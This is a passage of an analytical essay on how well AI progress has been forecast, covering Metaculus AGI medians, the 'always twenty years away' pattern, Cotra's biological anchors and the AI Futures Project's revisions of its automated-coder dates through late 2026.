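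Another worry is contamination, where test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and has most of its problems and solutions, but not a set of 50 that Epoch AI held back. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks during 2025, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. Either problem could make AI look more capable than it is. But the forecasters were predicting published scores, and they knew that companies tried to raise them. They allowed for this on SWE-bench Verified and still predicted too high a score. Contamination also can't explain the proofs of 2026, because nobody had the answers beforehand.

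Some forecasts were too high. The AI Digest respondents expected roughly seven to nine times as much growth in public concern about AI as there was, depending on the starting figure. Company leaders also overestimated the pace of progress. Todd estimates that what they predicted would take six months usually took six to 18. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings, so actual progress has been somewhere between the two. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, likewise put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later at about 75%.

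Leaders' predictions are also harder to score because they are often vague. For example, the collection *2025 in AI predictions* includes AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser's prediction that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. He was right if a 50% success rate is enough, since Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at that rate in February. At an 80% success rate, the best published time horizon was only about three hours in May.

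Correlated errors are the most serious problem with the record of AI forecasts. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single unexpected improvement in AI can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. In the Persuasion Tournament, domain experts gave the four AI outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. If all four outcomes reflected the same surprise, the combined ratio would be only about 3.

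Forecasters underestimated language models in 2021–22, in the tournament forecasts of 2022, and on LEAP in 2025. But the record covers only five years, and nearly all of it concerns one kind of technology, which happened to improve very fast. Concluding from it that forecasters always underestimate AI would mean extrapolating a short trend. Many of the worst errors came just before a jump in performance, such as those made by Minerva and o3, and forecasters usually did better once the jump was in their data.

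The next large set of Persuasion Tournament questions is due to resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does affirm it, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the correct outcome 99% and the experts 91%, which would hardly distinguish the two groups.

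## Whether predicted dates keep moving away

Most of the forecasts that can be scored so far underestimated AI. The older complaint is that forecasters overestimate it, and that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. By 1980 they still couldn't. But one failed prediction doesn't establish the pattern, which would require predictions made at different times to cluster around twenty years ahead.

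### Ninety-five public predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for the cluster in a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Wang and Potter had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

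People had phrased their predictions in many ways, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of any range, and if someone gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year. Some people had predicted only partial AI and about as many had predicted superintelligence, and he used their dates unchanged.

The most common predictions were for dates 16 to 25 years away, which accounted for 34 of the 95 (36%). That is a large share for a ten-year window, though gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Some of the clustering may come from how Armstrong coded the predictions. He had to judge whether a phrase like "within forty years" was a range or an end date, and if he treated it as a range, he would have recorded its midpoint, exactly twenty years.

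One cynical explanation for the cluster is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but late enough that nobody can prove the researcher wrong before retirement. Another is the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive just before they would otherwise die, in time to save them. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named the law in 2007 after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau.

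Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the person's expected death. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the data, the correlation between people's age and the number of years until their predicted date is −0.017. If people tended to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, 70-year-olds would predict it much sooner than 30-year-olds, and the correlation would be strongly negative.

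Armstrong and Sotala also considered how people had arrived at their dates. Some had relied on their feelings. Others had extrapolated computing power to the point where it would match some property of the brain, such as its operations per second. Armstrong and Sotala objected that this method works only if AI takes just "grind" (work and money) and no new insights, and that many predictors never tried to show this. If AI did need new insights, a date based on hardware would have to be pushed later once the hardware arrived without AI.

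### An error about experts

The paper also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explained why this was a mistake. The public dataset didn't record who was an expert, but it had a column for predictions based on "expert authority", which apparently meant relying on an expert's intuition, possibly the predictor's own, instead of on a model or an argument. That column had 62 entries, the same as the number of "experts" in the paper.

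So the paper counted some experts as non-experts because they had given reasons, and some non-experts as experts because they had relied on an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and at least three others appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, agreed and blamed a misunderstanding about what the data meant. Google DeepMind's 2025 report still repeats the mistaken conclusion.

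The cluster remains, because it doesn't depend on who was an expert. But when Armstrong sorted people by their actual field, it was much stronger in some groups. About 54% of AGI researchers, who work specifically on human-level AI, predicted it 10 to 25 years ahead, as did 47% of futurists. Among other AI researchers the figure was 27%, and among everyone else 13%. The groups were small, so the percentages are rough, but "always twenty years away" seems to describe enthusiasts better than the field as a whole.

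### Whether the distance stayed the same

AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some missing predictions, which left 65. The correlation between the year a prediction was made and the number of years until its predicted date was 0.13, so if anything the wait grew slightly. If people had collectively stuck to one date, the predicted wait would have been twenty years shorter in 2010 than in 1990. The median predicted date was 2024 for predictions made before 2000 and 2042 for later ones.

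The predicted dates have moved away, at least collectively. The test is weak because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other. The oldest ones suggest that the wait even got longer. All six predictions from before 1980 were for dates less than 30 years ahead, the median for the whole dataset, and AI Impacts puts the probability of this happening by chance at 1.6%.

None of this shows that any individual kept postponing their predicted date for AI, because different people made the early and late predictions. Kurzweil, for example, described his prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 as "consistent".

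### Which predictions people publish and remember

MIRI points out that people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to make public predictions. AI Impacts found some support for this by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. About half the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. Overall, the survey dates were around a decade later.

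This kind of selection could produce the saying by itself. Suppose that in every decade, only people who expect AI within thirty years publish predictions. Those predictions would always put AI about twenty years away, so the predicted dates would keep moving later, even if the typical researcher had gone from expecting AI in a hundred years to expecting it in forty.

The list of failures is selective for a different reason. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions that had already failed, and noted that their distances looked much like those of the other predictions. But until AI arrives, a predicted date can fail only by being too early. A 1970 prediction that AI would come in 2100 couldn't have been on a list of failures in 2012, however wrong it was. So these failures and Simon's can't show that forecasters were too optimistic on average.

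### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus provides a better record, because people have been answering the same two questions there since 2020. One is when the first "weakly general" AI will be publicly announced. To qualify, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a single system must do things like solve the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

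The other question, Matthew_Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), is harder. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a single system must pass as human for two hours with judges trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, average 90% on the MMLU exam questions, and pass a programming test. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises this definition as too strict because it includes robotics, and too lenient because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific insights.

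The table gives Metaculus's median date for each question and how far away it was. Some snapshots are undated, so their timing is approximate.

| When | Weakly general AI | Years away | General AI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 | Not yet asked | – |
| August 2020 | 2032 | 12 | – | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | 26 | – | – |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | 20.5 | Mid-2057 | 35 |
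| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | 2.8 | October 2031 | 8.5 |
| Around the start of 2025 | December 2026 | 2 | April 2030 | 5 |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | 1.8 | October 2033 | 8 |
| March 2026 | – | – | September 2032 | 6.5 |
| Around June 2026 | June 2028 | 2 | – | – |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | 1 | November 2030 | 4 |
| After November 10, 2026 | – | – | April 2030 | 3.4 |

The 2020 and 2021 figures for August and October come from a comment on a forum post, *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022). The post doesn't seem to distinguish the two questions, but its numbers match the weaker one.

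The wait changes by more or less than the date does, because time passes in between:

change in wait = change in date − time elapsed

If the median predicted date moves a year earlier over the course of a year, the remaining wait shrinks by two years, because a year has also passed. A later date lengthens the wait only if it has moved by more than the time elapsed.

On Metaculus, the predicted date for general AI has moved both earlier and later. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, it moved almost 26 years earlier, and the remaining wait fell by almost 27 years, as about a year had also passed. Between the start of 2025 and October of that year, the date moved three and a half years later, and the wait grew from about five years to eight. By late 2026, the date was back in April 2030, within two weeks of where it had been almost two years before.

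Forecasts for the weaker question have been more like the old joke since 2023. In just over three years the predicted date slipped by 29 months, so weakly general AI went from not quite three years away to two years away. The criteria are probably part of the reason. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as passed, leaving only the video game. But Mollick credited three different models, and the question requires one system that can pass all four. Someone still has to build or find such a system and demonstrate it, which AI companies may have little reason to do, so the date can slip even if AI is improving quickly.

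Treating the medians as the beliefs of a single forecaster would also be a mistake. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus users expected weakly general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence about 28 months after it. Together, those forecasts put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before users expected the first general AI. Medians don't add up exactly, and far fewer people had answered the question about superintelligence.

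### What came before the big moves

The huge fall between spring 2022 and spring 2023 is easy to attribute to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which both came out during that period. But much of it seems to have happened earlier. In July 2020 Metaculus opened a question about its own forecasts, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* AGI (2020). The answer turned out to be June 2030. Since the harder question didn't exist yet when this one opened, it presumably refers to weakly general AI. If so, about 12 of the nearly 17 years by which that date fell had gone at least five months before ChatGPT. (Top forecasters may have differed somewhat from the community as a whole.)

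That question also shows how hard it is to foresee a revision. The community's final forecast was May 2035, with a middle 50% range of May 2031 to October 2040. The result fell just outside that range.

In April 2022 the weaker question's median dropped from 2042 to 2036. Google's PaLM language model and several other impressive systems had just appeared, and a forum poster suspected that recent papers were responsible. But a commenter noticed that about 60 people had joined the question in a few days. Over a month, the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354.

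Newcomers may explain part of the change, as in AI Impacts' surveys. Suppose each forecaster had given a single date and all 70 newcomers had given very early ones. The new median would be the 177th of 354 dates, which is the 107th among the original forecasters' dates, or their 38th percentile. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) explains that Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which would make the shift larger. The papers may still have caused the drop by attracting people who already expected AI soon.

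The timing is puzzling on the harder question too. In the comments on Chris_Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), a reader plotted the question's predicted date, which drifted later throughout 2021 and then moved sharply earlier. The blogger Gwern thought this was odd, because 2021 had produced plenty of evidence that larger models worked better, and the shift seemed to start in December, before the models that might explain it. Another reader replied that the data was too noisy to identify the month, but the date had still drifted later for a year.

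The reader also extrapolated the revisions. The predicted date had been moving 5.5 years earlier each year, and a straight line implied that it would coincide with the current date on October 9, 2025. Using only the data from 2022 onwards gave October 31, 2023. In October 2025, the median predicted date was still eight years away. A forecast can fall quickly because people have belatedly noticed something, which is a one-time revision that doesn't imply further ones.

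Looking at many releases together is a better test of whether new models move forecasts. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied bond yields around 30 release dates and classified each release by whether the Metaculus date moved earlier or later around then. Andrews told MIT Sloan that forecasts moved more towards faster progress around the releases than at other times. This makes it more likely that releases have some effect. But the Metaculus date moved later around some releases, so a new model doesn't reliably bring it forward.

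But Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that forecasts shifted similarly around releases of closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Open-weight models tend to be less capable, so one would expect them to move forecasts less if evidence of capability caused the shifts. Björkegren's sample included 47 models released in under three years. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release, the average trading day falls in about two windows, so a forecast that moved for an unrelated reason would usually have moved close to a release. News about a model also often leaks beforehand, so a move before a release may still be a response to it.

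Most of the slip in 2025 probably came before GPT-5's release that August. In a Metaculus snapshot that appears to date from the first half of the year, the forecast for the harder question was already July 2033. GPT-5 did lengthen some people's timelines, including Greenblatt's, so it is easy to mistake it for the main cause.

In 2026 the same question's date moved earlier again, after METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview and during a run of AI proofs of open mathematical problems. Proofs don't bring AI closer to assembling a model car, so if forecasters reacted to them, they must have been reacting to something more general. They may also have been reacting to each other's forecasts, since Metaculus lists the AI Futures Project's November update among the factors relevant to the question.

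### Slippage at some times, a shrinking wait at others

Predicted dates have kept moving away in some periods but not in others. Public predictions made up to about 2012 slipped by roughly a year per year, although the sample is small and probably overrepresents bold claims. Such slippage can be rational for people who expect AI to depend on a lucky breakthrough. In AI Impacts' surveys, the expected wait shrank between 2016 and 2022, then fell sharply in 2023. On Metaculus, dates slipped in 2021 and again in 2025, but the predicted wait for general AI, as Metaculus defines it, has fallen by about nine tenths since spring 2022 and has been under twenty years since before spring 2023.

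The fall looks larger or smaller depending on the starting date. Sarma and colleagues and 80,000 Hours both write that Metaculus's median for AGI was 50 years away in 2020. But 80,000 Hours calls the 50 years a mean in its chart caption, and a few forecasters with dates in the next century could pull a mean far beyond the median. By June 2026, the predicted date on the weaker question was 22 years earlier than it had been in early 2020, but only four years earlier than it had been in August 2020.

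## Quantitative models and how their dates changed

When a Metaculus median moves, outsiders can only guess why. Quantitative models are easier to follow because readers can see which of the published inputs changed. Two of the best-known models of AI timelines use very different inputs, partly because the milestones seemed much closer when one was written than when the other was.

### Biological anchors

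In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, drafted a report that forecast transformative AI from the computing power needed to train it. Nobody knew how much that was, so Cotra compared it with several quantities from biology, called "anchors". The lowest was the computation a human brain performs before adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹. Estimates for training a neural network that runs on roughly as much computation as a brain fell in between. Cotra gave the human lifetime a weight of 5%, evolution 10% and the neural-network anchors 65%. Most of the rest went to an anchor based on the size of the genome and to the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

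The other half of the model estimated when someone could afford that much computation. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached a ceiling. Together these trends give about 1.3 doublings of effective computation a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 2.6 years. At that rate, even with no ceiling on spending, the highest anchor becomes affordable 44 years after the lowest, so the choice of anchor mattered far more than any plausible error in hardware prices.

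Cotra's median was around 2050. Almost no development in AI could directly correct the key input. GPT-3, released the same year as the forecast, was good evidence that larger models work better, but it didn't show how many operations evolution had needed. A new result could affect the forecast only by changing how much weight Cotra gave each anchor.

In 2022 Cotra moved the median ten years earlier, to about 2040. Cotra had lowered the threshold, because AI that could automate AI research might be enough to transform the world. Cotra had also come to think that training on short tasks might suffice, and had seen some surprisingly fast progress. At 2.6 years per factor of ten, a ten-year shift is like cutting the required computation almost ten-thousandfold. The shift reflected a change of judgment about what would be enough, and no one had measured the requirement that precisely. Such changes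 are probably unavoidable when a milestone is thirty years away and no existing system resembles it.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's model, first published in December 2025, also starts with computation but gets its threshold from the performance of recent systems.

The model first combines hardware and software into a single quantity, effective compute. If a company uses ten times as much computation to train an AI system, and its algorithms have become twice as efficient, effective compute rises 20-fold. In the original version, the forecaster then chooses the time horizon that an Automated Coder (AC) would need, and the model calculates how much effective compute would produce that time horizon.

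The next quantity is the growth rate of effective compute, which depends on hardware, human researchers and AI itself. AI can speed up research by writing code, and later by choosing better experiments ("research taste"). Faster research improves the algorithms, which raises effective compute, which makes AI better at research. If software accounts for half the growth in effective compute and AI doubles the speed of software progress, total growth becomes 50% faster, and a doubling time of 4.5 months falls to 3 months.

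Each forecaster gives a range for each uncertain parameter. A computer draws values from those ranges and simulates the future many times, which produces a distribution of dates. The forecaster then adjusts the distribution for things the model leaves out.

The model has many parameters, and the data don't determine all of them. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published the final forecasts they had each reached using the same model and data. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AC was November 2027, and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. The dates by which they were 90% confident differed by forty years, April 2030 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland. Forecasters can use the model to trace a disagreement to particular assumptions, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

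### The dates so far

| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 | First model |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Shorter doubling times; lower threshold for Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two new ways to locate AC |
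| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | METR's estimate of acceleration |

The dates in the table are for different milestones. A superhuman coder is somewhat more capable than AC, and a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can replace researchers as well as programmers. In 2025, Lifland's date moved two years later even though the new milestone was easier, so the table understates how far the forecast slipped. In late 2026, the date moved earlier even though the new milestone was harder, so the table understates that change too. Anyone who thinks SAR will probably arrive in 2027 must also think AC will probably arrive by then, so Lifland's median for AC must have moved at least two years earlier in under three months.

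### *AI 2027* as a forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group wanted to write a complete, plausible scenario because few existed.

AI advances faster in the story than its authors' median forecasts predicted. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, although the group's model gave December 2028. The group has said the story was close to most members' modes, the single years they considered most likely, which were mostly 2027 or 2028. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, the mode comes before the median, so a forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year for a milestone and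 still think it will probably arrive later.

Critics also argued that a scenario writer who keeps asking what will most likely happen next will usually end up with a story that is too fast, even compared with the mode. Suppose AI must pass through six stages, each of which most likely takes one month but takes two on average because of occasional long delays. Adding the most likely times gives six months. But if each stage follows a gamma distribution with a shape of 2, the most likely total is 11 months and the median is nearly 12. The group replied that "mode" referred to the most likely year overall, not to a sum of likely steps. That reply defends the 2027–2028 figures well, but it doesn't fully answer the objection to the story, which the group wrote one period at a time.

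Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario in February 2026, and the overall pace of about 65% reported earlier is an average of widely differing results. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the scenario had predicted 85%. The amount that AI sped up research was well behind the scenario, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives a pace of 75%, and taking their median gives 84%.

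The scenario has 21 months between its publication and the automation of coding. If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace, the same stretch takes 32 months (21 divided by 0.65), which puts the automation in December 2027. But Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they moved the date to mid-2028.

The December 2025 model put full coding automation about three years later than the April model, mostly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. A randomized trial by METR provided some evidence for this assumption, since AI tools from early 2025 had slowed experienced open-source developers down. The grading also shows that weak benchmark results weren't the main reason dates slipped in 2025. By the end of that year, METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory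 from the April model, though at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had originally published, which it had drawn incorrectly.

### April 2026: new data and a new threshold

The AI Futures Project gave several reasons for moving its AC dates about a year and a half earlier in April. It had switched to METR's revised time horizons and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his AC threshold from three years to one because of Opus 4.6.

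If the time horizon doubles at a constant rate from 1.5 hours, Kokotajlo's old assumptions put AC roughly 66 months away and his new ones put it roughly 42 months away. The shorter doubling time accounts for 16 to 18 of the 24 months and the lower threshold for 6 to 9, depending on which change one makes first. So about two thirds to three quarters of the revision came from a new estimate of a measured trend, and the rest came from lowering the threshold based on an impression.

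Lifland's date moved about as far, and he isn't listed as having changed his threshold. At his earlier figure of 125 working years, AC was about 17 doublings away, so shortening each doubling by a month would bring it 17 months closer.

The new trend also depended partly on judgment. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR had only six data points when it first suggested that growth had been faster since 2024. METR's revision strengthened the case for faster growth, but the forecasters still had to decide how much of the older, slower record to ignore.

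The group also gave a little weight to AI company researchers' repeated predictions that AI would soon automate their own work. It argued that if nobody at the companies had expected AC by 2029, that would have been good evidence against it, so some researchers expecting it must be at least weak evidence for it.

### August 2026: extrapolating uplift

In August the group started to rely mainly on coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers) because the time horizon required for AC was so uncertain.

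An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group extrapolated the uplift minus one:

time to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo thought that the current uplift was 2, that the uplift minus one was doubling every 5 months, and that AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. This puts AC in May 2028. The full model gave an earlier date because its doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more coding tasks and speeds up its own development.

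The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Months to AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift of 2 now, doubling every 5 months, AC at 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 4 now | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.04 now | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| AC at 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

All the values in the table come from Lifland and colleagues. The value of 4 was the average answer in Anthropic's staff survey in April. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of METR's experimental results, as something like a lower bound. The value of 32 is the uplift at AC in the full model's median case, and the group considered it a little too high.

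The choice of threshold matters much less with the uplift method. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays AC by less than four months, whereas the difference between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's earlier time-horizon thresholds changed the date by 31 months. But the current uplift is much harder to measure than the current time horizon, and lowering its assumed value from 4 to 1.04 also delays AC by 31 months. The group has mostly replaced uncertainty about the threshold with uncertainty about AI's current level. That seems an improvement, because better experiments could measure today's uplift, but nobody can yet observe the time horizon of a system that replaces programmers.

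### Whether to believe self-reported uplift

Uplift in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the latest survey covered Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who felt that uplift was growing more slowly.

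There are good reasons to distrust the surveys. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier one, criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold speed-up, taken literally, would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI and having staff who did everything, including thinking and attending meetings, four times as fast without it. The post calls this very unlikely.

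The forecasters reply that they mainly need the growth rate. If staff always overstate the uplift minus one by the same factor, the doubling time is still right. The bias would mislead them only if it grew over time, which could happen if, for example, excitement about AI inside the company also grew. Another survey does suggest slower growth. METR (2026) asked people how much AI changed the value of their work, and respondents estimated 1.3-fold for March 2025, 2-fold for March 2026 and 2.5-fold for March 2027. The first two figures imply a doubling time of about 7 months for the uplift minus one, and the last two imply more than 20. Value isn't the same as coding speed, and METR expects it to rise less, so these figures don't refute Kokotajlo's 5 months, but they do show how much the estimated doubling time depends on the survey question.

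METR (2026) now considers its randomized trials unreliable because some developers refuse to take part or leave out tasks they expect AI to speed up, which makes the measured uplift too low. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, avoided surveys and started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about code quality.

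### The revenue anchor and the agreement between methods

The group's third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is about a year of progress. The group expected growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a tenfold increase in the revenue assumed to correspond to AC delays the forecast by 15 months.

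Companies report their revenue, so the current level is fairly certain, but revenue is the least direct of the three measures. It also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers instead of training models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Anthropic had been driving the industry's faster revenue growth and might slow down now that it had caught up with OpenAI.

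Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date for AC, which made him slightly more confident. He hadn't calculated the dates before choosing his parameters, but the answer people expect can influence their choices even if they haven't done the calculation. Someone who already believes AC is about two years away will tend to feel that AI is about two years short of it on any measure, whether hours, uplift or dollars. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. It tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his.

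The agreement would have been more impressive if different people had chosen each threshold without knowing the other thresholds. It also depended on the forecaster, since Lifland used the same three methods and his forecasts remained more than two years later than Kokotajlo's.

Some of the August changes pushed dates later. The old version had assumed that AI wasn't yet speeding up research, so its forecasts were too early once AI was doing so. The new version also included the time needed to train a model before better algorithms become useful, which slowed the predicted progress after AC. Part of the change in dates between April and August may also reflect the group's decision to assume no deliberate slowdown.

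### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, holding around fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

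The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

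Newer, unreleased models make it much less plausible that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Someone who looked only at public models could argue for that view, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A single jump would change forecasts of distant milestones much less than a steeper trend would. The newer models also raised Anthropic's earlier estimate of about 1.7 to METR's 1.9.

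Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. Epoch AI had found in April that three of four capability measures had accelerated because of reasoning models, a human invention. Reasoning models probably can't explain METR's result, since the first ones came out during the period METR used as its baseline. The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 matches METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, since 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 for the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 for the top.

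A 1.7-fold speed-up of total progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considered the case where AI doubles total progress by speeding up software research, while training compute keeps growing at its old pace. If software used to account for half of all progress, it must now improve three times as fast for the total to double, or 2.5 times as fast if it accounted for two thirds. But research also needs computing power for experiments. If labor and computing power matter equally and only labor speeds up, the labor speed-up must be the square of the software speed-up, so a two- to threefold increase in software progress requires four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raised this to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as research goes faster. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12.

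If the uplift is really about 10, AI was far ahead of Kokotajlo's August forecast. His assumptions implied an uplift of about 2.5 in November, and reaching 10 would have taken another 13 months at his doubling time.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

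labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

With this formula, tripling software progress through labor alone requires 7.4 times as much labor. If computing power for experiments grows as fast as labor, tripling both is enough, and labor accounts for only 55% of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. In multiplicative terms, half of a doubling is a factor of 1.4, not 1.7.

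This objection to the forecasts holds even if AI deserves some of the credit because Anthropic bought the extra computing power after AI had made it more useful. AI labor can multiply very quickly, while more experiments require chips and data centers. If much of the past year's acceleration came from chips, the next year's acceleration depends on how many more Anthropic can get.

Because of Anthropic's redactions, the public can't check most of this. METR disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Cotra, the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the current acceleration. The index scores are public, so outsiders can debate whether progress has doubled, but the step from 2 to 1.7 depends on redacted evidence.

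*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside forecasters in August therefore lacked evidence that already existed. It is somewhat reassuring that METR could say which conclusions relied on redacted material, and that the redactions don't seem to have hidden a slower pace.

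### November 2026: when the model was wrong

The AI Futures Project accepted METR's estimate even though Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had given such a large speed-up less than a 4% chance in August. In the February grading, AI's contribution to research had been well behind *AI 2027*, but Lifland and colleagues now put it five months ahead of the scenario.

Suppose a forecaster fully trusts the old model and so gives a true speed-up of at least 1.7 a 4% chance. Suppose also, using made-up numbers, that METR would report a figure that high 70% of the time if the true speed-up were at least 1.7, and 15% of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, the forecaster should raise the 4% to only 16%. The AI Futures Project moved much further, so its members must have trusted METR's judgment more than their own model. That seems right given METR's access to Anthropic,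 but it means the November forecast depends much less on the model than the earlier ones did.

The group then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
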